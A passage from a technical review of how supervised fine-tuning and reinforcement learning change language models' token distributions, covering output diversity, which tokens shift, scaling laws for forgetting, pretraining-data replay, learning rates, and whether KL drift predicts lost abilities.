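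To test the explanation, they replaced the ordinary loss with losses designed to counter each process. Focal loss gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts well, so rare patterns count for more. GEM computes the gradient from a sharpened copy of the model's distribution. The copy matches the training token sooner than the real distribution does, so training takes less probability from the alternatives. Each loss restored some variety, and combining them restored the most. The combination also restored the most on NoveltyBench, where a classifier counts how many of ten responses are really different. For the Mistral model, the count was 6.6 after ordinary SFT and 8.2 with the combined loss.

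These results show that the training loss causes much of the narrowing, but they don't separate the two processes well. Focal loss is supposed to fix ignorance, but at the study's setting it multiplies the gradient by only about 0.004 once the observed token reaches a probability of 0.9. Sharpening then almost stops, which would preserve old options as well as help new ones. GEM also does less to raise the probability of tokens that are already likely.

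A more direct test measured a model's first-token probabilities when it was prompted for an integer between 1 and 5. Compared with ordinary SFT, the combined loss made valid answers more likely without concentrating probability on fewer of them. This kind of measurement suits the question, but the test covered only one prompt.

Variety matters most when a user can take many samples and keep the best. On MinervaMath, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with ordinary SFT solved 30.9% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. The same model trained with the combined loss solved 38.6%, although its average attempt was no more successful (14.7%, against 15.1% for ordinary SFT). The two versions were sampled at different temperatures, 1.0 for ordinary SFT and 0.3 for the combined loss, so the loss may not account for the whole difference.

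### Which positions change

Fine-tuning affects some tokens in a response more than others. The best-known early measurement comes from Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had a chat model write an answer, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the same question and the answer so far, then checked where the base model ranked the chat model's next token. They called a position unshifted if that token ranked first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

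Between Llama 2 7B and its chat version, 77.7% of token positions were unshifted on 1,000 test questions, and 92.2% were either unshifted or marginal. Two models trained with SFT alone also had few shifted positions. The shifted tokens mostly concerned style and safety, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" and "cannot". In an answer about the smallest dog breed, the word "Chihuahua" and the figures for its size were at unshifted positions. The differences were largest at the start of a response and shrank as it went on.

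Lin and colleagues concluded that this kind of training mostly teaches style, and that the knowledge comes from the base model. As evidence, they showed that base models can answer well without further training when the prompt includes three example answers. Their conclusion seems fair for the chat models of 2023, but the measure understates the effect of fine-tuning in two ways.

The base model predicts each token from the text the chat model has already written. Given the opening "Thank you for asking! The", it only has to continue a helpful reply. Without that opening, it might have repeated the question or made up another one. A few changed tokens at the start can therefore lead to a completely different response, even if the two models agree on almost every token after that.

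Ranks also don't measure confidence. In the worked example, the third token's probability rises from 0.51 after two steps to 0.82 after five, but its rank stays the same. That is a large change for someone who uses token probabilities to decide which answers need checking. So a high share of unshifted positions isn't evidence that fine-tuning has preserved calibration.

### Sparse changes under reinforcement learning

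*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared whole distributions instead of ranks, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measure averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint. It has the same value whichever distribution comes first, and its maximum is ln 2, or about 0.69. The paper treated anything above 0.1 as high. In the worked example, the divergence from the starting distribution is 0.03 after one step and 0.13 after two.

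One study compared Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, with two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. One version was trained with SimpleRL, which restricts how far the model can move from the base model, and the other with DAPO, which has looser limits and no penalty for moving away. On solutions to problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the divergence between the base and trained models' token distributions was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. As in the chat models, the changes were larger near the beginning of a response. They also rose slightly near the end, where the model formats its answer and stops.

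Where the distributions changed, training mostly reordered tokens that were already plausible under the base model. At high-divergence positions, the trained model's top token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and 90% for SimpleRL. Under DAPO, only about 5% of these top tokens had a base probability below 0.01. Around 30% of them were already the base model's top token. Those positions would be classed as unshifted under Lin and colleagues' measure, although their probabilities had changed a lot.

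To test how much these few positions matter, Meng and colleagues swapped tokens between the models. In one experiment, the base model wrote the solution, but the next token was drawn from the trained model wherever the two distributions differed by more than a set amount. In the reverse experiment, the trained model wrote the solution and the base model supplied the tokens at those positions. The table gives the results on AIME 2024, counting only swaps that changed the token.

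| Main writer | Tokens swapped in from | Swapped tokens per response | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | SimpleRL model | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| Base model | DAPO model | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| SimpleRL model | Base model | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO model | Base model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Swapping a few dozen tokens was thus enough to give the base model the whole gain from SimpleRL, or to remove that gain from the trained model. On the 2025 problems, swapping 13 tokens per response raised the base model's accuracy from 5.3% to over 14%, slightly above the SimpleRL model's. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of swaps allowed, starting with the first few. The tokens that the base model put into the trained models' solutions mostly looked reasonable to a human reader, but they still made the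 reasoning go wrong.

The result is a little less surprising than it sounds, because the program swaps tokens exactly where the models disagree. With enough swaps, the mixture must behave much like the model that supplies them. The program also needs both models at every position to know where to swap, so the base model couldn't have found those 38 places alone. The experiment does show how few such places there are, and that accuracy can change a lot even when the average drift is small.

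### How SFT compares

When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen base model with SFT, many more positions changed, and the divergence was higher throughout the response, not just near its ends. The changes were concentrated where the base model was uncertain (its distribution had high entropy). This agrees with the gradient rule, because the gradient is close to zero for a token that the base model already predicts confidently and correctly. At these uncertain positions, the fine-tuned model's entropy was much lower than the base model's, so SFT had sharpened the distribution as well as shifting it. However, the base model may have been uncertain partly because the SFT model's text was unfamiliar to it.

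The pattern was weaker for reinforcement learning. SimpleRL also mainly changed uncertain positions, but DAPO sometimes overturned the base model's confident predictions.

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitation Game*, provide the closest comparison using the older rank measure. They rewrote programming problems as exam questions set in everyday stories and trained models on them in two ways. SFT used worked solutions, mixed with ordinary mathematics problems, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, rewarded correct final answers.

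| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

SFT and GRPO also shifted different kinds of tokens. After SFT, the shifted tokens included many words used to state the problems, such as "requested", "allowed" and "grid". After GRPO, they were more often words used in the calculation, such as "count", "sum" and "operation". GRPO caused the smaller shift but raised Qwen3-4B's average score on general reasoning tests more, from 58.9 to 62.7, compared with 61.6 for SFT.

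The SFT figure of 78.9% is close to the 77.7% for Llama 2's chat version, but the starting points differ. Zhang and colleagues began with models that were already instruction-tuned, so their figures leave out whatever that earlier tuning changed. The comparison between SFT and GRPO is also somewhat uneven, because SFT used a learning rate five times as high and ran for about 1,500 steps, against 190 for GRPO. Some of the difference may come from the amount of training, although Meng and colleagues found the same contrast in a comparison they describe as controlled. Reinforcement learning also has a built-in advantage, since it trains on answers that the model was already fairly likely to write.

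### Raw medical, legal and mathematical text

All of these measurements concern models that learned to answer questions or solve problems. Models are also commonly adapted by continued pretraining on raw text, such as medical journals or court rulings, but token-level measurements of this are scarce. The mathematical results above come from models trained on worked solutions and rewarded answers, not on textbooks or research papers. The earlier comparison of Medical-Llama3-8B with Llama 3 8B gives only one total for each passage, so we can't tell from it whether the change is in drug names or in punctuation.

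Fine-tuning on raw medical or legal text probably changes different tokens than fine-tuning on assistant responses, because raw text has no assistant greetings or refusals to learn. Every token in it counts toward the loss, including names, doses and statute numbers. The base model often predicts these tokens worst, so each one produces a large gradient. But a particular fact may appear only once or twice in the training data, while the habits of medical or legal writing recur in every document, so the updates mostly accumulate toward those habits rather than toward individual facts.

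Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, found that models learn factual knowledge steadily but slowly during fine-tuning, and that doing so takes up a good deal of the model's capacity. A short run on medical text, or one that trains only small LoRA matrices, might therefore make a model sound like a doctor well before it knows much more medicine.

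Researchers could check this with existing methods. They could run the base model and the adapted model on medical documents that neither has seen, record the probability and rank of each actual next token, and compare the changes for medical terms with those for ordinary words. Using real documents would also avoid a weakness of the chat comparisons, which test both models on text the fine-tuned one wrote.

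## How do dataset size and domain distance determine how far a model drifts?

Researchers have rarely tracked single tokens in models trained on raw domain text, but they have measured how the average loss changes. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) pretrained five models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on web text. They then trained each one further on text from twelve domains of the Pile, including court opinions, computer code and mathematics problems. In 1,500 runs, they varied the amount of domain text from 0.3 to 30 million tokens and the share of pretraining text mixed into it from 0% to 5%. They call this fine-tuning, but it is also small-scale continued pretraining because the models learned to predict raw text.

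They measure forgetting as the rise in the model's loss on held-out pretraining text. This rise equals the increase in KL(text‖model), and it would also equal the drift, KL(base‖tuned), if the base model matched the text perfectly. The text comes from the web rather than from the base model, so the rise only approximates drift.

### The U-shaped curve

During fine-tuning, the loss on the training text keeps falling toward zero as the model memorizes it. The loss on other text from the same domain falls at first and then rises. The loss on pretraining text rises the whole time.

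Bethune and colleagues compared their models at the lowest point of the U, since a developer would normally keep that version. Comparing them after a fixed number of steps would have mixed undertrained models with badly overfitted ones. For the smallest model, the full 12,000 steps make about 1,300 passes over 300,000 tokens, but only 13 passes over 30 million.

Stopping when the loss on unseen domain text is lowest also explains why more data leads to more drift here. A larger dataset takes longer to memorize, so that loss keeps improving for longer, and the model takes more steps away from its base before training stops.

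### The two scaling laws

For each domain, Bethune and colleagues fitted two formulas, or scaling laws, to the losses at the lowest point. The first gives the loss on the target domain:

target loss = A / (N^α × D^β) + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of unique fine-tuning tokens, so repeated passes over the same data don't increase D. The exponents α and β set how quickly the loss falls as N and D grow. A sets the overall scale, and E is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited data.

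The second law gives the loss on pretraining text:

pretraining loss after = pretraining loss before + A × D^β / ((1 + B × p) × N)^α + E

The letters are the same, but their values come from a separate fit. D is now in the numerator, so more fine-tuning data means more forgetting, while a larger model forgets less. Here p is the share of pretraining text in the mixture, and B sets how strongly that text reduces forgetting. Because (1 + B × p) multiplies N, mixing in pretraining text has the same effect in the formula as using a larger model.

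In this law, E is a small rise of 0.05 or 0.06 nats that remains even for a huge model and a tiny dataset. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Pretraining ended with very small steps, and fine-tuning returned to steps about three times as large, which undid some of the benefit of the small ones.

The second law's average error is 0.49% of the total pretraining loss, or about 0.015 nats if that loss is 3 nats. This error is small compared with the largest rises in loss, but not compared with the differences between domains in the largest model.

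### A worked example

Take the 41-million-parameter model and 3 million tokens of DM Mathematics, a collection of computer-generated problems. The fitted constants are A = 389, B = 9,135, E = 0.06, α = 0.74 and β = 0.44. With no pretraining text mixed in, the rise in pretraining loss is

389 × 3,000,000^0.44 / 41,000,000^0.74 + 0.06 = 275,000 / 430,000 + 0.06 = 0.70 nats

A rise of 0.70 nats doubles the model's perplexity on pretraining text. Mixing in 1% of pretraining text multiplies N by 1 + 91.35, or about 92. This divides the first term by 92^0.74, or about 28, and reduces the rise to 0.08 nats.

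The table repeats the calculation for eight of the twelve domains, again with 3 million tokens.

| Fine-tuning text | 41M model | 41M model, 1% pretraining text | 1.27B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (OpenWebText2) | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Wikipedia | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Medical abstracts (PubMed) | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Court opinions (FreeLaw) | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Computer code (GitHub) | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
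| Research papers (arXiv) | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| DM Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

For the largest model, 1% of pretraining text lowers the predicted rise to 0.06 or 0.07 for all twelve domains, and almost all of that remaining rise is the constant E.

The published exponents are rounded to two decimals, and because they are applied to numbers in the millions, small rounding errors noticeably change the results. An error of 0.005 in α changes the first term for the smallest model by about 9%. At worst, rounding could put the 0.70 for mathematics anywhere from 0.60 to 0.82, and the 0.15 for Wikipedia anywhere from 0.13 to 0.17. Rounding could therefore change the order of close neighbors in the table, but it can't explain the gap between mathematics and Wikipedia.

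Dataset size matters far more for some domains than for others. For the smallest model, going from 0.3 to 30 million tokens raises the predicted increase from 0.29 to 1.82 nats for mathematics, but only from 0.13 to 0.17 for Wikipedia. Ten times as much data removes 35% of the reducible part of the target loss (everything above E) for mathematics and about 5% for Wikipedia, while a model 31 times larger removes 19% for mathematics and 36% for Wikipedia. These differences make sense if the base model already predicts encyclopedia text about as well as its size allows but still has a lot to learn about the mathematics problems.

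### What the constants show about domain distance

Bethune and colleagues describe mathematics as very different from the pretraining text and Wikipedia as similar to it, but they judged this by inspection. Their law has no term for domain distance. Each domain has its own constants, so predicting the drift for a new domain requires some fine-tuning runs on it first.

No single constant works as a measure of distance. Old books have the highest β, at 0.48, above mathematics at 0.44. B is 1,544 for OpenWebText2 and 544 for arXiv papers, although OpenWebText2 is surely closer to a pretraining set of web pages. Several combinations of constants can fit the same losses almost equally well, so the individual values mean little apart from their combined prediction.

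Those combined predictions look like a ranking by distance. For the smallest model, web pages and Wikipedia are at one end of the table, and multilingual parliamentary debates and synthetic mathematics problems are at the other. Medicine and law, two common targets for specialized models, are much nearer to the Wikipedia end. But the order depends on the amount of data. With 0.3 million tokens, the predicted rise is 0.10 for medical abstracts and 0.13 for Wikipedia, but with 30 million tokens, it is 0.35 for the abstracts and 0.17 for Wikipedia.

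Measuring distance by the drift itself would also be circular, since the distance is supposed to explain the drift. A proper test would measure each domain's distance before fine-tuning, preferably in several ways, and check whether it predicts the drift.

Another way to study distance is to keep the domain fixed and change the pretraining text. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) does this by adding some of the domain's data during pretraining instead of saving it all for fine-tuning. The early exposure helped most when the rest of the pretraining text contained little from that domain, and it still helped when fine-tuning also included general text.

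### Mixing in pretraining data

The gradient rule suggests why one pretraining sequence in a hundred can prevent most of the forgetting. At the start of fine-tuning, the average gradient from pretraining text is almost zero, because pretraining has already brought the loss on that text close to a minimum. As the model drifts, its predictions on that text get worse, and the gradient pulling it back toward its old predictions grows. The pretraining text therefore has most of its effect where the model has begun to forget.

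Little pretraining text is needed. In one run with the smallest model, Bethune and colleagues reached the lowest point after about 1,800 steps, when the model had seen only about 600,000 tokens of pretraining text. But the text has to be varied, because when they limited the supply and trained for a long time, the model overfitted the repeated pretraining text too.

Mixing in this text hardly affected the target loss. With only 900,000 tokens of company emails, it improved the model's predictions on new emails because it slowed overfitting. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found larger benefits. In a model with 150 million parameters and 4 million target tokens, replaying general text made the target data up to 1.87 times as efficient. In models with 8 billion parameters, replay raised the success rate on web navigation tasks by 4.5% and accuracy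 on questions in Basque by 2%.

The best share of replayed data can be higher than 1%. In *EvoLM* (2025), around 5% worked best when a 1-billion-parameter model was further pretrained on 50 billion tokens, over a thousand times as many as in Bethune and colleagues' largest dataset. Replaying 1.6 billion tokens was too little, and replaying 16 billion left too few for the new domain.

When the original pretraining text isn't available, text sampled from the model itself works about as well for replay, as Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Forgetting in Language Models*. They fine-tuned an instruction-tuned Llama model with 1 billion parameters to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Given only the marker that begins a document, the model generated passages resembling its pretraining text, which they used for replay. Penalizing the KL divergence between the old and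 new models' predictions for this text almost eliminated the drop in scores on three tests of general knowledge.

The KL penalty worked equally well on another model's pretraining text. But training on that substitute text with the ordinary next-token loss made the model forget more than it did with no replay at all. This is probably because the ordinary loss trains the model to imitate the substitute text, which is itself a new domain, while the KL penalty only keeps the model's existing predictions from changing.

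### Steps, passes and learning rate

In Bethune and colleagues' law, D reflects more than the number of unique tokens, because a larger dataset also means more steps before the lowest point. To isolate the effect of unique tokens, researchers would have to vary the dataset size while keeping the number of steps and the learning rate fixed.

Once the loss on new text from the target domain reaches its lowest point, further passes over the training data raise it again, while the pretraining loss keeps rising. But a model can also drift without repeated passes. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Kalajdzievski (2024) fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B for 260 steps, in a single pass over either instructions with answers or recent news articles. All the runs used LoRA, with small matrices of six different sizes. Kalajdzievski measured forgetting as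 the cross-entropy on Wikipedia text, using the base model's predictions as the targets instead of the real next tokens. This is closer to drift than an ordinary loss is, because it also counts a change from one wrong prediction to another.

Forgetting rose as a power law in both the number of steps and the number of trained parameters. But it was almost linear in the fine-tuning loss alone, with an R² of 0.945 for the instructions and 0.974 for the news (an R² of 1 is a perfect fit). Each 0.1-nat drop in that loss added 0.17 nats of forgetting when the model was trained on the instructions and 0.11 when it was trained on the news. Kalajdzievski concluded that neither stopping early nor training fewer parameters could avoid forgetting, because both only move the model along the same line.

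Later studies varied the learning rate, and their results no longer fell on a single line. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models on dialogues at a range of learning rates. Among runs that reached the same training loss, scores on six tests of general ability fell more in those with higher learning rates.

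Rofin and colleagues traced this to the effect of each step. Doubling the step size rotated the model's internal representations about twice as far but reduced the loss by less than twice as much, so a model that takes larger steps has to change more to reach the same loss. They matched the runs on training loss, not on performance on new dialogues, so the experiment can't show which learning rate gives the best assistant.

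Taking more training steps doesn't in itself make a model forget more. Marek and colleagues pretrained models with 6 million parameters on English and fine-tuned them on Spanish until they reached a fixed loss. At low learning rates, halving the rate doubled the number of steps needed, yet the models trained at lower rates forgot less English. The benefit shrank as the rate fell, while the compute required kept growing. With replay, they could use a high learning rate and avoid most of the forgetting, which made training much faster.

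A larger model also forgot less in a run with more steps. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to use software tools, always for two passes over the data. Compared with the settings that gave the highest tool-use score, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered that score by 1.03 percentage points, equivalent to one of the test's 97 examples, but preserved 9.27 points more on tests of earlier abilities. Because its batches were smaller, this run took more steps in the same two passes.

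A developer who chooses the learning rate only by the score on the new task can pick one that causes severe forgetting for almost no gain on that task. Bethune and colleagues mostly used a single rule for setting the learning rate, so the drift their law predicts for a given dataset could be higher or lower under another rule.

### Larger models

When Bethune and colleagues fitted their law only to models with up to 334 million parameters and datasets of up to 3 million tokens, it predicted the pretraining loss of the larger models fine-tuned on the larger datasets with an average error of 0.83%. Their largest model is small by current standards, and evidence from larger models only partly agrees with the law.

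*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared published models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after further training. It counted the questions that a model answered correctly before and incorrectly after, and subtracted the number expected from lucky guesses. Continued pretraining on code or mathematics caused low to moderate forgetting, and larger models forgot slightly less. The mathematics models forgot more than the code models, as the law would predict for the same amount of data. Instruction-tuned models forgot little when developers trained them further on small sets of reasoning examples. With large sets, the results were mixed and no single factor explained them. These models differ in much more than size, so the study is weaker evidence about any one cause than a controlled experiment would be.

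*CapTrack* (2026) reports no consistent relation between model size and forgetting across most abilities, with a few exceptions such as citing sources, where small models lost more. Kalajdzievski discusses an older finding by Luo and colleagues that larger models forget more, and suggests this is because they reach a lower fine-tuning loss. The claim that larger models forget less is therefore well supported only up to about a billion parameters.

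Differences in the amount of pretraining may explain some of the disagreement. Bethune and colleagues pretrained every model on about 100 tokens per parameter, whereas Llama 3 8B was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

### Are heavily pretrained models easier to damage?

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that extra pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. They compared copies of the open model OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining. The copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was a better base model than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, but after instruction tuning it scored about 2% lower on several standard benchmarks, no better than a copy trained on half as much text. The larger OLMo-7B did not decline this way up to 3 trillion tokens, though that is only about 430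 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for OLMo-1B.

Springer and colleagues also added random noise to the parameters of small models. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer, so the problem isn't specific to any fine-tuning dataset.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, use an approximation that separates the base model's part in forgetting from that of fine-tuning:

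rise in pretraining loss ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × curvature

The formula estimates forgetting from the distance between the old and new parameters and the curvature, which is how sharply the pretraining loss bends upward in the direction of the move. Doubling the distance quadruples the predicted forgetting, and doubling the curvature doubles it. In experiments, the formula usually overestimated forgetting, especially at high learning rates, but the curvature did grow with the amount of pretraining.

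They then pretrained models with a method that favors low curvature. When they fine-tuned a 60-million-parameter model on code, its pretraining loss rose by 0.1 with the method and 0.5 without it, at the same loss on code. Using the method only for a final 50 billion tokens of OLMo-2-1B's training reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics, but didn't help after fine-tuning on text about music.

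Researchers disagree about why long pretraining makes models more fragile. Marek and colleagues emphasize capacity. One of their 6-million-parameter models, pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, couldn't improve at Spanish without getting worse at English, even with a penalty for changing its English predictions, but a model of the same size pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter could.

Rofin and colleagues instead emphasize that developers lower the learning rate toward the end of pretraining. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, had a constant learning rate for most of its pretraining. Its sensitivity to noise stayed flat during that time and rose sharply once the rate began to fall, as did the amount it forgot when fine-tuned. Capacity alone doesn't easily explain such a sudden change. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation.

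The falling learning rate probably isn't the whole explanation either. In Springer and colleagues' controlled experiments, the rate fell to zero in every model, yet models with more pretraining still forgot more. But developers can change the learning rate more easily than they can change capacity. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters without lowering the rate at the end. Models trained this way can look worse than conventional ones right after pretraining, but they consistently performed better after SFT.

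## Does drift from the base model predict lost abilities?

A model's loss on pretraining text can rise without the model losing anything a user would notice. To check for lost abilities, researchers compare the model's accuracy on old tasks before and after fine-tuning. They can't test every old ability, so it would help to have an easily measured kind of drift that predicts the losses. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) claims that the KL divergence between the starting model and the fine-tuned one, measured on prompts from the new task, predicts how much the model forgets, whatever the training method.

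### The experiments behind the claim

Shenfeld and colleagues took an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters and fine-tuned it separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. For each task they trained dozens of models with either SFT or GRPO, varying settings such as the learning rate. The GRPO runs used a reward for correct answers only, with no penalty for drifting from the base model. They measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, factual knowledge, instruction following and programming. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can in simulation, then checked whether it could still open and close drawers.

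Reinforcement learning improved accuracy on the new task and barely changed it on the old ones. SFT reached similar accuracy on the new task but reduced accuracy on the old ones much more, especially after training on mathematics. Repeating SFT on the chemistry questions with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters gave the same trade-off between new and old tasks.

To run many more trials, they built a small network that labels pictures of digits and of clothing. They then fine-tuned it on parity, so that any even digit counted as a correct label for a picture of a 4. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. The task has many equally correct solutions, just as a question can be answered correctly in many different wordings. Including copies saved partway through training, they had about 500 networks per method.

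A quadratic function of KL fit the forgetting with an R² of 0.96 in the digit network and 0.71 in the language models. KL and forgetting both grow during training, so we would expect some correlation within one method. The stronger evidence comes from the digit network, where results from reinforcement learning and from SFT with two different arbitrary labelings all fell on the same curve.

The fit is looser in language models. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the scatter to noisy estimates of KL and accuracy, and point out that the errors around the curve average zero. But errors average zero in any least-squares fit with a constant term, so this doesn't rule out a missing factor.

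### Choosing labels that keep the model close

The evidence closest to showing cause comes from an experiment that changed the labels. Suppose the digit network, shown a 4, gives each of the five even digits a probability of 0.18 and each odd digit 0.02. If every even picture is labeled "0" in training, the network learns to put all its probability on 0, and KL(tuned‖base) is ln(1/0.18), or 1.71 nats. A network that gives each even digit 0.20 also always answers with an even digit, but its KL is only ln(0.20/0.18), or 0.11 nats, the lowest possible for a network that is always right.

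Shenfeld and colleagues calculated this closest distribution for every picture, drew labels from it and trained on them with ordinary SFT. The resulting networks forgot less than those trained by reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network already trained by reinforcement learning also matched that network's trade-off. So, at least in this network, SFT doesn't have to forget more than reinforcement learning, and how much it forgets depends on the labels.

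Whether forgetting depends on KL is less certain. Labels that agree with the network's existing predictions also produce smaller average gradients, which change the weights and internal activations less. The experiment changed all of these together, so it can't isolate the effect of KL. It also covered only the digit network, because finding the exact closest distribution for a language model would require scoring every possible answer.

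### Why on-policy training stays close

On-policy training uses answers sampled from the model being trained. Suppose a model answers a question with correct solution A 30% of the time, correct solution B 10% of the time and something wrong otherwise. A program checks the samples and discards the wrong ones, leaving 75% A and 25% B. Of all distributions that contain only correct answers, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the model, ln(1/0.40) or 0.92 nats, because it keeps the model's 3:1 ratio of A to B. Training moves the model toward this distribution, and the next round samples from the updated model.

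SFT may instead train on a solution from another source that this model would write once in a thousand attempts. Learning to give it every time means a KL of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, even though the answer is no more correct.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeated rounds of this kind lead to the closest always-right solution. The proof assumes that the model has a geometric property, which neural networks generally lack, and that each round of training nearly reaches its target. Real training takes a small step per round, so A, which the model samples more often, can become more likely relative to B. But even if the model ended up writing only A, its KL would be 1.20.

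GRPO also differs from SFT in that it lowers the probability of wrong answers. To separate this effect from that of sampling from the current model, Shenfeld and colleagues trained on the chemistry questions with two other methods. One used only the model's own correct answers and caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. The other, a form of preference training called SimPO, used fixed right and wrong answers from outside sources and caused about as much forgetting as SFT. The reduced forgetting therefore seems to come from sampling from the current model.

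In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. They also found that SFT could be a more efficient substitute if the model generated new training answers at the start of each pass. This caused little or no forgetting, whereas SFT on answers generated once by the starting model caused severe forgetting.

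This last result fits the theory poorly. Of all the distributions that always give right answers, correct answers sampled from the starting model come from the one closest to that model, yet SFT on them moved the models far from where they started. The sharpening described earlier is probably the reason, since training made two passes over at most five answers per prompt.

### Where the prediction fails

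Chen and colleagues also tested the claim about KL directly, on two small instruction-tuned models. The table gives the average drop in accuracy on other tasks, in percentage points, and KL(base‖tuned), where "base" is the starting model. The starting model generated the "own answers", and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model generated the "outside answers".

| Model and training | Instructions: drop | KL | Knowledge: drop | KL | Arithmetic: drop | KL |
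|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, SFT on own answers | 6.9 | 52.4 | 34.6 | 39.3 | 25.3 | 796.7 |
| Llama 1B, SFT on outside answers | 26.2 | 61.1 | 28.9 | 48.4 | 24.2 | 1,254.7 |
| Llama 1B, GRPO | 1.6 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 4.1 | −0.6 | 70.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, SFT on own answers | 3.0 | 25.0 | 14.0 | 3.0 | 19.5 | 896.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B, SFT on outside answers | 6.2 | 47.8 | 11.9 | 9.2 | 29.5 | 846.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, GRPO | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 34.9 |

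Across all 18 runs, the correlation between KL and forgetting is 0.52. Its square is 0.27, compared with the R² of 0.71. The correlation is weak partly because it pools the tasks. After GRPO on arithmetic puzzles, Llama had a KL of 70.6 and had forgotten nothing. After SFT on outside answers about following instructions, it had a KL of 61.1 and had lost 26.2 points. Calculated separately for each task, the correlations are 0.75 for instructions and 0.90 for both knowledge and arithmetic, so a KL value is hard to interpret without knowing which task it comes from.

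The gap between GRPO and SFT accounts for much of those higher correlations. Between the two kinds of SFT, the one with the larger KL forgot less in four of six cases. KL was therefore useful for distinguishing reinforcement learning from SFT, but not for choosing between two SFT datasets, which is the choice a developer with no automatic way to check answers would need it for.

In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) tested whether drift predicts lost abilities when models are trained on raw documents. They trained instruction-tuned models on synthetic news stories or biomedical texts and measured KL per token on those documents. On the news stories, KL correlated with forgetting at 0.22 to 0.54. On the biomedical texts, its correlation with lost instruction following was −0.54 for Llama and −0.55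 for Qwen, and its correlation with lost mathematical ability was 0.39 for Llama and −0.40 for Qwen.

Each correlation is based on six runs, so it must exceed 0.81 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the 5% level. None does, so the negative values don't show that drift protects a model. But they are evidence against a universal law that drift strongly predicts lost abilities. If the true correlation were 0.84 (the square root of 0.71), six runs would very rarely produce −0.55.

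### Which text the drift is measured on

The best explanation for the disagreement is that these studies measured drift on the new task but forgetting on old ones. Khan and colleagues proved a bound on score changes, but it applies only when KL is measured on the test's own prompts. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that KL measured on the new task's prompts can replace KL on the old tasks' prompts only if the tasks are similar enough.

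If drift on new-task text caused forgetting, penalizing it should help, but three studies found little or no reliable benefit. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) reports that when SFT runs on Qwen3-8B penalized KL(tuned‖base) over the new answers, weak penalties left forgetting essentially unchanged, and stronger ones could reduce learning without restoring old abilities. In Padmanabhan and colleagues' runs on news stories, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still lost 10.9 points in instruction following with a KL penalty, compared with 14.9 without it. Luo and colleagues trained models on five visual reasoning tasks in turn and found that GRPO's usual penalty reduced learning without reliably reducing forgetting.

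The KL penalty that worked for Marek and colleagues, by contrast, applied to text resembling the pretraining data. So drift on such text probably causes the lost abilities, and drift on new text predicts them only when the two kinds of drift are correlated. When a model learns new facts from documents, its predictions on those documents have to change, and KL measured there includes both the wanted change and any side effects.

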